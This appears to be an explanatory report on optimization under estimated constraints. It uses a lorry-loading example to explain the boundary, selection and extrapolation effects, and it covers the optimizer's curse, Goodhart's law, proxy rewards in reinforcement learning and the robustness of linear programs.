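# Optimization under estimated constraints: do solutions end up where the estimates are least reliable?

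## What it means to optimize under an estimated constraint

Constrained optimization is the search for the best option that stays within a limit. Engineers, investors, logistics planners and developers of machine-learning systems all do it, often without knowing exactly how much of the limit each option uses. They estimate it with a measurement, a statistical model or a simulation. If the estimate is accurate for some options and too low for others, it matters whether the search tends to choose options for which it is too low, because those options may exceed the limit.

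A haulier loading gravel faces the problem in its simplest form. In Great Britain, an articulated lorry with six axles may weigh up to 44 tonnes if it meets certain conditions, according to the government's summary *HGV maximum weights* (2010). Suppose the empty lorry weighs 15 tonnes and the customer pays by the tonne. The haulier wants to load exactly 29 tonnes, but must rely on a scale that may be wrong. The *Consolidated code of practice* for Britain's vehicle examiners sets an accuracy limit of 150 kg per axle for scales that weigh axles as they roll over. For six axles, that is 900 kg, or about 2% of 44 tonnes. Scales built into the lorry are less accurate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1213* (2019) requires them to be accurate to within 5% on a nearly full vehicle, and allows an error of 10% for first-stage equipment.

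The *objective* is the quantity the optimizer maximizes, or minimizes if it is a cost. Here it is the payment, which rises with the load x. A *constraint* is a condition a solution must meet, written g(x) ≤ d, where d is the limit; for the lorry, g(x) = 15 + x and d = 44. The *feasible set* contains every option that meets all the constraints, here every load from 0 to 29 tonnes. A constraint is *active* when the chosen solution meets it with nothing to spare, as the weight limit is at 29 tonnes. A lorry full of foam insulation runs out of space long before it reaches 44 tonnes, so its volume limit is active rather than its weight limit, and a small error in the scale doesn't affect the load. Real lorries also have a weight limit for each axle, which a badly placed load can break even when the total is legal.

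An *estimated constraint* is one that the optimizer checks using an estimate, ĝ(x), instead of the true value, g(x). If the scale reads 3% low, the haulier stops loading when the display shows 44 tonnes, but the lorry weighs 45.4. If it reads 3% high, the haulier stops at a true weight of 42.7 tonnes, which is legal but about 1.3 tonnes short of a full load. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of error optimistic and the second pessimistic. The pessimistic error loses the haulier some income, while the optimistic one earns the haulier extra and leaves others to pay for the added road wear. *HGV maximum weights* cites the usual assumption that road wear grows with the fourth power of axle weight, so 10% more weight means 46% more wear.

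The obvious protection is a *margin*, a distance kept between the estimated value of a constraint and its limit. If the scale never errs by more than 3%, a haulier who stops at a reading of 42.68 tonnes is legal even in the worst case. When the scale is accurate, the haulier carries 1.32 tonnes less paid load than the limit allows.

*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2024) names two separate measures of error. The function value error is the difference between the constraint function's estimated and true values at the chosen point. The feasibility error is the amount by which the chosen point violates the true constraint. If a scale reads one tonne low for a half-empty lorry that is well under its weight limit, the function value error is one tonne and the feasibility error is zero.

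### Why the best option often lies on the limit

The table compares two cargoes carried in the same lorry. Gravel earns £10 a tonne. Peaches crush one another, so as the load x grows, the amount that arrives undamaged first rises and then falls. The peach figures follow an invented formula, x − x²/40.

| Load (t) | Gross weight (t) | Gravel: payment (£) | Peaches: sound fruit (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
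| 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 100 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 35 | 200 | 10.0 |
| 29 | 44 (the limit) | 290 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 45 (too heavy) | 300 | 7.5 |

Any load of gravel below 29 tonnes leaves room for another shovelful, which would earn more, so no load below the limit can be the best one. The same argument holds for any number of quantities, provided the objective is linear and not constant. From a point strictly inside the feasible set, a small enough step in the direction that increases the objective stays inside the set, so the original point was not optimal. In two dimensions, the feasible set is like a fenced field on a hillside of constant slope, where someone who keeps walking uphill stops only at a fence, usually in a corner.

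The objective for peaches peaks at 20 tonnes, well below the weight limit. A scale that reads low cannot cause an overload, because the haulier does not want to load more than 20 tonnes. The scale would change the choice only if it read more than a quarter too high, which would rule out a legal load. A curved objective does not guarantee safety, though. If the fruit were sturdier and the peak were at 35 tonnes, the haulier would again load up to the weight limit. Safety depends on whether the option that would be best without the limit lies beyond it.

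### Three effects, and what would show each one

The suspicion that optimizers end up where estimates are least reliable combines three claims. They have different causes, and one may hold in a given case without the others.

The **boundary effect** occurs when the optimum lies on the estimated limit, so that even a small error can put it over the true limit. It can happen with just one scale and one lorry. If the estimate is too lenient as often as it is too strict, about half of all solutions chosen this way break the true limit. A more accurate estimate makes the violations smaller but not less frequent. Evidence for the effect would be solutions that have no slack in the estimated constraint and that stop breaking the true limit when something moves them inward. If solutions break the true limit despite having plenty of slack, the boundary effect is not the cause.

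The **selection effect** is the tendency of a search over many options to pick one whose constraint value happens to be underestimated. Suppose a depot has ten identical lorries, each with its own built-in scale, and the dispatcher gives the biggest order to whichever lorry seems able to carry most. Even if the scales are right on average, the dispatcher will tend to pick a lorry whose scale reads low. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in choosing how an automated agent should act. Estimating the risk of every candidate and taking the most aggressively optimized one that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk is underestimated. One can test for the effect by comparing the chosen option with unchosen options equally close to the limit. The selection effect is supported if the estimate understates the constraint value more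 at the chosen option, or if that gap widens as the number of options grows. Equal errors in both groups would count against it.

The **extrapolation effect** occurs when the search leaves the region in which the estimate was fitted or tested. A scale that a technician has checked only up to 30 tonnes may behave differently at 44. Zhu and Burer explain that a solution far from the training data can be optimal under the fitted model but infeasible in reality. As a remedy, they study a validity domain, an extra constraint that keeps the search near the data. Errors that grow with distance from the data, and violations that fall when a validity domain is added, would support the effect. Violations where data are plentiful would need another explanation. Distance needs a careful definition because, according to an argument Zhu and Burer cite, in spaces of about a hundred dimensions or more a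 new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the old ones (the smallest convex region that contains them all), so nearly every new point would count as extrapolation by that standard.

Thind and colleagues ran several of these comparisons using simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and the water network of Hanoi. In each, they replaced one constraint with a model fitted to simulated data, then had a solver minimize many objectives under that fitted constraint. Without a margin, the solver's decisions broke the true constraint in 49%, 37% and 51% of cases. The boundary effect alone would produce roughly these rates if errors were equally likely to fall in either direction, so we can't tell from the rates alone whether anything else contributed to the violations.

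Thind and colleagues used held-out data to size the margin so that, for about 90% of random inputs, the true constraint value would not exceed the estimate plus the margin. It came close to that target on random inputs, but it hardly helped at the returned decisions. Violation rates there fell only to 49%, 35% and 49%, and in 6 of 15 runs violations were more frequent with the margin than without it.

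A second study, on the reactor and the chemical plant, compared coverage at random inputs, at returned decisions, and at unchosen inputs equally near the boundary. Coverage held at the random inputs in all 30 runs. At the returned decisions it fell below 90% in 26 runs, and was as low as 17%. In almost every run it was also 12 to 70 percentage points lower there than at the unchosen inputs, so closeness to the boundary cannot account for the loss.

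The remaining possible explanations are selection and extrapolation, which this comparison does not fully separate. The unchosen points were random draws from the region of the data, whereas a solver may return a point in a sparsely sampled corner. Extrapolation does not seem to be the full explanation, because when Thind and colleagues confined the solver to a box around the training inputs, between 20% and 39% of decisions still broke the constraint, depending on the simulation and on how much cost they allowed. But a box also has sparse corners, so some extrapolation may remain.

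They also added a penalty that pulled the solver toward a fixed point inside the feasible set. As the penalty grew, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. This fits the view that the objective lowers coverage by pushing solutions toward the boundary, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because under a heavy penalty all the decisions lie close to one point, and full coverage then mostly reflects a good fit there.

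A construction from the same paper shows how a margin can work on average and still fail at the point the solver chooses. The points lie in a square with sides of length 1 and coordinates u and v. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1, but the estimate leaves out u and checks only v ≤ 1, so it is too lenient by u. A margin of 0.9 covers the 90% of random points with u up to 0.9, and tightens the check to v ≤ 0.1. If the objective mainly rewards large v, the solver always goes to the line v = 0.1. If the objective also slightly favors small u, the solver stops at u = 0, where the true sum is 0.1 and the constraint holds. With the same estimate and margin, a slight preference for large u moves the solver to u = 1, where the sum is 1.1 and the constraint fails. Whether an optimizer ends up where the estimate is worst therefore depends on whether the objective and the error increase in the same direction.

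For one of the two types of model that Thind and colleagues tested, enlarging the margin to cover 99% of random inputs protected the returned decisions but made their objective values 20% to 26% worse. Thind and colleagues propose testing a margin on a sample of the decisions the solver returns. They checked 22 of the margins that passed such a test, with a target of at most 12% violations, on new objectives, and none exceeded 5% violations.

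### Which part of the problem is estimated

So far the haulier has known the price and estimated the weight, but a haulier could also know the weight and have to estimate the price. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) describes both kinds of problem. In the first, a fitted model estimates the use of a resource, and the optimizer must keep that estimate below a cap d. In the second, the fitted model estimates profit, which is part of what the optimizer maximizes.

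With an **estimated constraint and a known objective**, the haulier receives exactly the expected payment, but the lorry may be overweight. With a **known constraint and an estimated objective**, such as a certified weighbridge and a guess at next week's gravel price, the lorry is legal, but the income may be lower than expected. It will be lower on average if the haulier picked the best-looking of many uncertain offers, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The load is still at the limit, but this is the true limit, so there is no boundary effect. When **both are estimated**, an option can rank first because its payoff is overestimated, its use of the limit is underestimated, or both.

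An estimated objective can be rewritten as an estimated constraint. Maximizing an estimated profit f̂(x) is the same problem as maximizing a number t under the constraint t ≤ f̂(x), which is always active. This equivalence explains why the selection and extrapolation effects occur in both settings. The consequences of an error still differ, since overstating profit means earning less profit than predicted, while understating a lorry's weight means loading it beyond the legal limit.

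### Goodhart's law

Much of the existing discussion of these problems goes under the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone leans on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write of a goal and a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the thing actually wanted, and distinguish four ways in which optimization breaks the link between them:

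- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the noise in the proxy.
- Extremal: selection leads into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes in the system, and the intervention itself breaks the relationship.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals causes the breakdown.

Regressional Goodhart corresponds to the selection effect, except that the proxy is the estimate ĝ(x) and selection favors low values rather than high ones. Extremal Goodhart corresponds to the extrapolation effect. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance. The boundary effect has no counterpart among the four Goodhart variants, since it requires a separate objective that pushes the solution against a limit.

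*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional type does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because noise that inflates the winner's score need not make the winner a bad choice. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example that it credits to Garrabrant. If goal and proxy follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, the option with the highest proxy value will fall short of its score but still have the highest expected goal value. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimizing a proxy stays useful when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, but becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors come to dominate.

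Those results concern an estimated objective, where a rough estimate can still lead to a good choice. They are less reassuring when the limit is estimated. A haulier who ranks ten jobs by a rough guess at their profit will usually pick a decent one. But a haulier who loads a lorry until the scale reads 44 tonnes, the limit, will be overweight if the scale reads even a few kilograms low.

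## Why maximization favours options whose constraint is underestimated

When a haulier loads gravel until the scale reads 44 tonnes, the true weight depends on the scale's error. Write the estimate as ĝ(x) = g(x) + e, where e is the error, and suppose that e is symmetric around zero, so that the scale reads high as often as it reads low. The haulier stops at the load x* where the estimate equals the limit d:

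g(x*) + e = d, and therefore g(x*) = d − e.

The lorry is too heavy whenever e is negative, which happens half the time, without any selection among options.

The size of the error affects only how overloaded the lorry is. If e is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, an overloaded lorry exceeds the limit by 0.8σ on average. Extra limits make violations more frequent. A solution that stops at five estimated limits with independent errors breaks at least one of the true limits 97% of the time (1 − 1/2⁵).

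With a margin m, the haulier stops where the estimate equals d − m, and the lorry is too heavy only if e is below −m. For normal errors, a margin of one σ reduces violations from 50% to 16%, and two σ reduces them to 2.3%. These figures assume that the error at the chosen point is an ordinary draw from the error distribution, which is no longer true once a search compares many options.

### The lowest of many estimates

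Suppose a dispatcher has N options with true constraint values g₁ to g_N, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Each estimate is correct on average. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the lowest estimate is no higher than the estimate for option 1, or for option 2, or for any other. Averaging over the errors gives

E[min ĝᵢ] ≤ min gᵢ.

The chosen option's true value cannot be below min gᵢ, so on average its estimate either matches or understates that value. The proof assumes only that the errors average zero, so they need not be normal or independent of one another. The estimate matches the true value on average only if the option with the lowest true value always has the lowest estimate too.

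The gap is easiest to calculate when all the options have the same true value, because it is then the expected lowest of N errors. For independent normal errors, that is about −1.5 standard deviations for N = 10, −2.5 for N = 100 and −3.2 for N = 1,000. A margin of two standard deviations, which covers nearly 98% of single estimates, therefore does not cover the average error of the lowest of 100. With normal errors the gap grows slowly, by only about 0.7 standard deviations from 100 options to 1,000. It can grow much faster with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common.

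Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the counterpart of this inequality for an estimated objective. In Q-learning, which they studied, a program estimates the long-run value of each action and updates its estimates using the highest estimate at the next step. If n actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. That is a third of ε for two actions and two thirds for five. Each update then builds on values that earlier updates have inflated. For a goal that is 60 steps away and worth 1, with five actions at each step, they calculated that learning should be expected to fail unless ε is below about 0.009.

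Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal, using several methods of approximating the values. With one of the less successful methods, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. The bias is largest when the actions are equally good and smallest when the best action's value is so much higher than the next best's that their ranges of error don't overlap. They therefore expected the bias to be strong in navigation, where many small movements are about equally useful, and weak in games with few good moves. A cost critic, which estimates an agent's future costs, can underestimate them for the same reason if the agent favours actions with low estimated cost.

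### A worked example

Most constrained searches discard every option whose estimated constraint value exceeds the limit, then choose the one with the highest payoff among the rest. Suppose the limit is 10 and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Three options have true constraint values of 9, 10.5 and 12, and their known payoffs are the same numbers. Only the first option is actually within the limit, and it has the lowest payoff.

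The option at 9 passes the check 84% of the time, the one at 10.5 passes 31% of the time, and the one at 12 passes 2.3% of the time. The search avoids a violation only if both unsafe options fail the check, which happens 68% of the time (0.977 × 0.691). So the best option that passes breaks the limit 32% of the time.

Now suppose there are ten copies of each option, each with its own error. The search stays within the limit only if all twenty unsafe options fail the estimated constraint, which has probability 0.68 to the tenth power, or about 2%. It therefore breaks the limit about 98% of the time, even though no estimate has become less accurate.

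| What the search returns | One of each, estimate at most 10 | Ten of each, estimate at most 10 | Ten of each, estimate at most 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option costing 12 | 2% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| Option costing 10.5 | 30% | 77% | 6% |
| Option costing 9 (safe) | 57% | 2% | 77% |
| Nothing | 11% | under 0.1% | 17% |

The average error at the chosen option also grows. The estimate understates that option's cost by an average of 0.6 with one copy of each and 1.4 with ten.

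A margin of 2, which requires an estimate of at most 8, cuts violations in the larger menu to 6%. However, 18% of the time none of the ten safe options passes, and the search then almost always returns nothing. With only one copy of each option, the same margin would reject the only safe option 84% of the time. A long menu creates the need for a large margin, but it also makes one practical, because at least one safe option is likely to have a low enough estimate.

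### Whether the choice lands on the least reliable estimate

So far every estimate has been equally noisy. When the noise varies, an unsafe option is much more likely to pass if its estimate is unreliable. Suppose two options are both truly 1 over the limit. The one whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 passes 2.3% of the time, while the one whose error has a standard deviation of 2 passes 31% of the time.

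Noise has the opposite effect on options truly within the limit, making them less likely to pass. An option that is 1 under the limit passes 98% of the time with the accurate estimate and only 69% of the time with the noisy one. If half the options are 1 over the limit and half are 1 under, the check passes exactly half of the accurately measured options and half of the noisily measured ones, so it doesn't favour noise overall.

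If unsafe options have higher objective values than safe ones, the search selects an unsafe option whenever one passes the estimated constraint. Among the unsafe options that pass, those with noisy estimates outnumber those with accurate estimates by about 14 to 1. If the objective is unrelated to the constraint, then among options that pass, maximizing it does not favour unsafe options over safe ones.

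Searching for the lowest estimate favours options whose estimates are noisy. Among ten options with the same true cost, the lowest error averages −0.8 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and −3.1 if it is 2. If the search covers both groups, the lowest estimate will usually come from the noisier one.

### When the effects disappear

The boundary and selection effects disappear if the constraint is known exactly, and they hardly matter if the payoff peaks well inside the limit, as it did for the peaches.

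If all the options share the same error, the selection effect disappears but the boundary effect remains. Suppose a single scale weighs everything in the worked example, so every estimate is off by the same amount. The option at 10.5 then passes whenever the shared error is −0.5 or lower, which happens 31% of the time. Ten copies of that option would pass or fail together, so the violation rate is 31% whether the menu has three options or thirty.

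Estimation errors do little harm when there are few options to select from, or when the errors are small compared with the gaps between options. If the standard deviation in the worked example were 0.1 instead of 1, the estimate for an option at 10.5 would have to be five standard deviations too low for the option to pass. Even with ten copies of that option, the search would break the limit about three times in a million. This protection depends on the gap between 10 and 10.5, and a load of gravel has no such gap.

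### The optimizer's curse and its correction

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the selection effect in an estimated objective the *optimizer's curse*. *Optimizer's curse*, an online reference entry, quotes their simplest example. Three alternatives are all truly worth zero, and each has an independent normal estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who trusts it expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 alternatives, the disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

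The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* “The Optimizer’s Curse”, traced the original figures to a simulation error. When neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations rather than 0.22. At two standard deviations apart it is 0.21 rather than 0.05, and at three it is 0.07 rather than zero. The decision-maker is disappointed on average in all three cases, despite picking the truly best alternative 73%, 92% and 98% of the time respectively.

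Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It combines each estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how the true values vary before anyone measures them. If the prior is normal with mean μ and variance τ², and the estimate has a normal error with variance σ², then

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The noisier the estimate, the smaller w is, and the further the correction pulls the value toward the prior mean. The correction remains valid after selection because it already accounts for all the estimates. The winner is chosen using only those estimates, so knowing which option won adds no information. If the prior is right, the winner's corrected value is right on average, however many options there were.

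When applied to a constraint, the correction raises estimates that are below the prior mean. Suppose true costs have a prior mean of 10.5 and a variance of 1.5, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, so w is 0.6. An option with an estimated cost of 10 then has a corrected cost of 10.2, which is over the limit. The correction raises these low estimates more when they are less reliable. If two options both have an estimated cost of 9, the one whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a corrected cost of 9.2 and passes, while the one with a standard deviation of 2 gets 10.1 and fails.

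Correcting the average bias does not ensure that a solution stays within its limit. An option whose corrected cost is exactly at the limit of 10 still exceeds it half the time because of the boundary effect. For 95% confidence that an option stays within the limit under the same prior, its original estimate must be no higher than about 7.5.

The correction depends on an accurate prior. Suppose the analyst believes that costs average 9 when they really average 10.5. The analyst's correction then admits options with estimates as high as 10.67, which is more lenient than using no correction at all. The analyst would give an option at that threshold a 50% chance of breaking the limit, but the true chance is 78%. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), which explains Smith and Winkler's argument, likewise warns that the correction fails if the assumed prior differs from the true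 one. As a partial remedy, it suggests a hierarchical prior, whose mean and variance are estimated from the options being compared. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) argues that selection may make Bayesian estimates especially sensitive to the prior. Its method, designed for online experiments, reduces that sensitivity by adjusting the amount of correction separately for each experiment.

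### Checking the choice on fresh data

Another way to deal with selection is to measure the chosen option again. The choice did not depend on the error in the new measurement, so the second estimate is correct on average, and this requires no prior.

In the worked example with ten copies of each option, suppose the search accepts its pick only if a second, independent estimate is also at most 10. It then accepts an unsafe option 24% of the time instead of 98%, and rejects its pick 74% of the time. But if it moves on to the next-best option after each rejection and applies the same test, it ends up with an unsafe option 63% of the time. The second estimate then loses much of its value because it has become part of the selection.

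In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, while checking its constraints on data not used to fit it. The constraints limited how the classifier treats different groups, for example by requiring that no group's false positive rate exceed the overall rate. A common way to enforce such constraints is to give each one a *multiplier*, a penalty per unit of violation, and to raise it until the classifier satisfies the constraint. If the same dataset is used to fit the classifier and set the multipliers, a flexible classifier can learn to satisfy the constraints on those examples without satisfying them in general.

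Cotter and colleagues fitted the classifier on half of the training data and set the multipliers on the other half. The second half then influences the result mainly through a few multipliers, one for each constraint, which leaves little room to overfit to it. For two versions of the method, they proved a bound on the gap between constraint violations on the held-out half and in the wider population. The bound does not depend on how complex the classifier is.

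They also tested simplified versions, to which the proofs do not apply, on four real datasets. One task was to predict which communities have high crime rates. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on all the data met its limits in training, but its worst violation on test data averaged 2.2 percentage points. With the split, the worst case was 0.8 points inside the limit, but the error rate rose from 17.3% to 19.9%. On a dataset about reoffending, the split reduced the worst violation from 3.8 points to 0.4 and raised the error rate from 35.3% to 37.8%. The split also helped on a dataset about income, but it made almost no difference on one about matching business listings, where the violation went from 7.3 points to 7.2.

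These results fit the selection effect, since the violations shrank when the constraint penalties were set using data not used to fit the classifier. The boundary effect remains, because an average violation near zero means that the classifiers are close to the limit, with individual runs on either side of it.

### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes

A second dataset is less useful if it is only used to fit another model of the same kind. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied this problem for estimated objectives in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, where they call the optimizer's curse the *winner's curse*. They examine research that fits a model to past data, uses it to find a better policy (a rule for deciding who gets what) and then reports how much the policy would gain.

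They searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers of this type. Of these, 53 measured the gain with a model's predictions of what would have happened under the new policy, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the policy. The sample is not representative of all applied research, because it comes from one journal and includes only papers whose abstracts report an improvement.

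Many of the papers gave no reason to trust the predicted gain. Bastani and colleagues grouped the reasons that others gave into four: the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated; the past data come from random assignment; the family of models is rich enough to contain the truth; or the researchers split the data and trained separate models to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues showed with two constructed examples that a large false gain can remain despite all of these.

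In one example, a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose until it peaks at 99% of the maximum, then drops to zero at the maximum. Someone who fits a straight line through the origin to data from evenly spread doses gets an excellent fit, with a typical error of about 6% of the peak benefit. The line keeps rising, so its highest point is at the maximum dose, where it predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit but the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because a second large sample produces the same line. The large errors are in the top 1% of doses, where they hardly affect average accuracy, but that range includes the dose with the highest predicted benefit.

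A richer family of models would avoid that mistake, so the other example uses a family that contains the truth. Past decisions sent nearly all refugees to town B rather than town A. Employment actually depends on a trait of the refugee, not on the town. Because almost everyone went to B, the data can't show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a standard method that favours small coefficients to keep estimates stable, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then predicts a benefit from matching people to towns, though none exists. Repeating the exercise on new data gives nearly the same split, and so nearly the same false benefit.

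Bastani and colleagues then simulated a larger version of the refugee problem, calibrated to published work on resettlement in the United States. Each simulated location had an exact capacity, so the constraint was known and only the objective was estimated. They generated outcomes so that no assignment to the 43 locations could raise expected employment above that of random assignment. After training on 33,000 simulated refugees, the method from the earlier work still estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

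The ranking of model types changed with the details of the simulation. One evaluation relied only on the outcomes of refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them. It was unbiased, but so few refugees matched that its estimates varied enormously.

The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can report a large gain where there is none, but it doesn't show that the gains for real refugees are false. Bastani and colleagues note that after they shared their critique, one of the original research teams developed estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes, and that these did establish gains.

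A second measurement on held-out data removes the selection effect only if its errors are independent of the errors that led to the choice. Cotter and colleagues used new examples to observe how often the fitted classifier broke its limits. The models in the constructed examples instead used new data to repeat the same guess about cases with little or no data. Margins are subject to the same problem. Three of the 53 papers used robust optimization, which plans for the worst case within a range of possible errors, but Bastani and colleagues point out that the range is reliable only if the family of models contains the true model.

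### Solutions that leave the data

In the examples so far, the data were sparse where the error occurred. A search can also end up where there are no data, which is the extrapolation effect. In *Overcoming the Optimizer's Curse*, Tsiourvas and Perakis (2024) looked for inputs that maximize the output of a trained neural network. One of their networks recognized handwritten digits, and they looked for the image that most strongly produced the answer "3". The only constraint was that each of the 784 pixels must lie between black and white, which is an exact limit, so again only the objective was estimated. The resulting image did not look like a 3. Tsiourvas and Perakis call this the optimizer's curse, but this report classes it as extrapolation.

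They added a constraint based on the *local outlier factor*, which compares how densely the data surround a point with how densely they surround its neighbours. A score near 1 means the point fits in with the data, and a score well above 1 marks an outlier. In their small illustration, an isolated point scored 8.65. The constraint is a validity domain of the kind Zhu and Burer study.

The score is hard to optimize over directly. Tsiourvas and Perakis studied a common type of network that is linear within each of many small regions, and they kept only the regions that contain at least one typical data point. If the score uses a single nearest neighbour, a limit on the score inside such a region becomes a limit on the distance from that data point, and standard software can solve the resulting problem quickly.

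With the constraint in place, the best image for "3" resembled a 3. Across 120 problems on 12 networks, the method found the highest-scoring realistic input 91 times, and the next-best method did so 29 times. These results support the claims that an unconstrained search moves away from the data and that a validity domain can keep it close. The tests measured the network's output and whether the input resembled the data, but not how far the output was from the truth, so they don't show how much error remains near the data.

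### A wrong objective inside exact limits

Exact limits can also contribute when optimization goes wrong, even though the solution never breaks them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, which specifies how to act in each situation, from the rewards it receives. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric account of how this happens when the agent optimizes a proxy reward that differs from the true one. The account explains why the true reward often rises at first and then falls as the agent gets better at earning the proxy.

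They describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists form a convex shape with flat walls in many dimensions. The walls are exact because they follow from the environment's rules, for instance that an agent can't often act in a state it rarely reaches. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of its list, so finding the best policy means maximizing a linear function within these walls, which is a linear program.

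Suppose a policy has two coordinates, u and v, with u ≤ 2 and v ≤ 1. The proxy reward is u + 2v and the true reward is 2v − u. The directions in which the two rewards grow fastest are 53 degrees apart. An agent that starts at (0, 0) and follows the steepest increase in the proxy reaches the limit on v at (0.5, 1), and the true reward rises from 0 to 1.5 along the way.

There the agent reaches the wall at v = 1. The proxy still grows with u, so the path turns and follows the wall to (2, 1). Along this stretch the proxy rises from 2.5 to 4, while the true reward falls from 1.5 back to 0. The proxy was equally wrong before the turn, but while the agent could move freely, improving the proxy also improved the true reward. The wall prevents further increases in v, which would raise both rewards, so the agent can only improve the proxy by increasing u, which lowers the true reward.

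A turn doesn't always lower the true reward. If the true reward were 2u + 2v, it would keep rising along the wall. But each new wall changes the direction of travel and could make the true reward fall, and this risk grows as the proxy and the true reward get further apart. Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in four kinds of small simulated environment, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They varied the environment, the rewards and the strength of optimization, and collected 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

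They also derived a rule for stopping before the true reward falls. Suppose we know that the true reward's direction differs from the proxy's by at most an angle θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is then at most φ + θ from the true one, and it can lower the true reward if that sum exceeds 90 degrees. The rule is therefore to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum rate. In the example above, sin θ is 0.8. The agent gains at the maximum rate before the wall but at only 0.45 of that rate along it, so the rule stops it at (0.5, 1), where the true reward is highest on its path.

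In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it stops at the same point for every true reward within θ of the proxy, including those that would have kept rising. With a true reward of 2u + 2v, for example, stopping at the wall would yield 3 instead of 6.

The rule also needs a value for θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing it on the method and amount of data used to produce the proxy, or on expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the agent may keep optimizing past the safe stopping point, and in the worst case the true reward falls as far as it would without the rule.

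## Linear programs solved with slightly wrong data

A *linear program* is an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear: each quantity is multiplied by a fixed coefficient, and the products are added up. Suppose the haulier can carry gravel, which pays £10 a tonne and takes up 0.6 cubic metres per tonne, and woodchip, which pays £14 and takes up 4. The lorry holds 29 tonnes and 65 cubic metres. With x tonnes of gravel and y tonnes of woodchip, the problem is to

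maximize 10x + 14y, subject to x + y ≤ 29, 0.6x + 4y ≤ 65, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

A load of gravel alone earns £290, and a load of woodchip alone earns £227.50. The best mix is 15 tonnes of gravel and 14 of woodchip, which earns £346 and reaches both the weight and volume limits. On a graph, the feasible set has four sides, and this mix is the corner where the weight and volume lines cross. With n quantities, a corner is a point where at least n constraints are active, counting the requirements that no quantity be negative. If a linear program of this kind has a best value, at least one corner attains it, so solvers usually return corners.

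If two lines cross at a shallow angle, a small error in the data for one moves the corner where they meet a long way. Gurobi's *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, part of the manual for a commercial solver, measures this sensitivity with a condition number. A value of 10ᵏ means the solution may have up to k fewer accurate digits than the data. But a planner who has already committed to a solution needs to know whether it still meets the constraints when the true data differ from the estimates.

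### Ninety problems from a test library

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied this question on 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs for testing solvers. The objective was known, but the constraints were uncertain.

They had to guess which coefficients were uncertain. They treated every coefficient in an equality constraint as exact, and also any inequality coefficient that equals a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, such as 1 or 0.25. They assumed that the rest, such as −8.598819, describe some technical process and are accurate to three or four digits at most. They solved each problem with the library's data, kept the solution fixed, and changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%.

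In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side (the number d in g(x) ≤ d). The violation was over 100% in six of those problems, and 210,000% in one, PILOT4 (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009).

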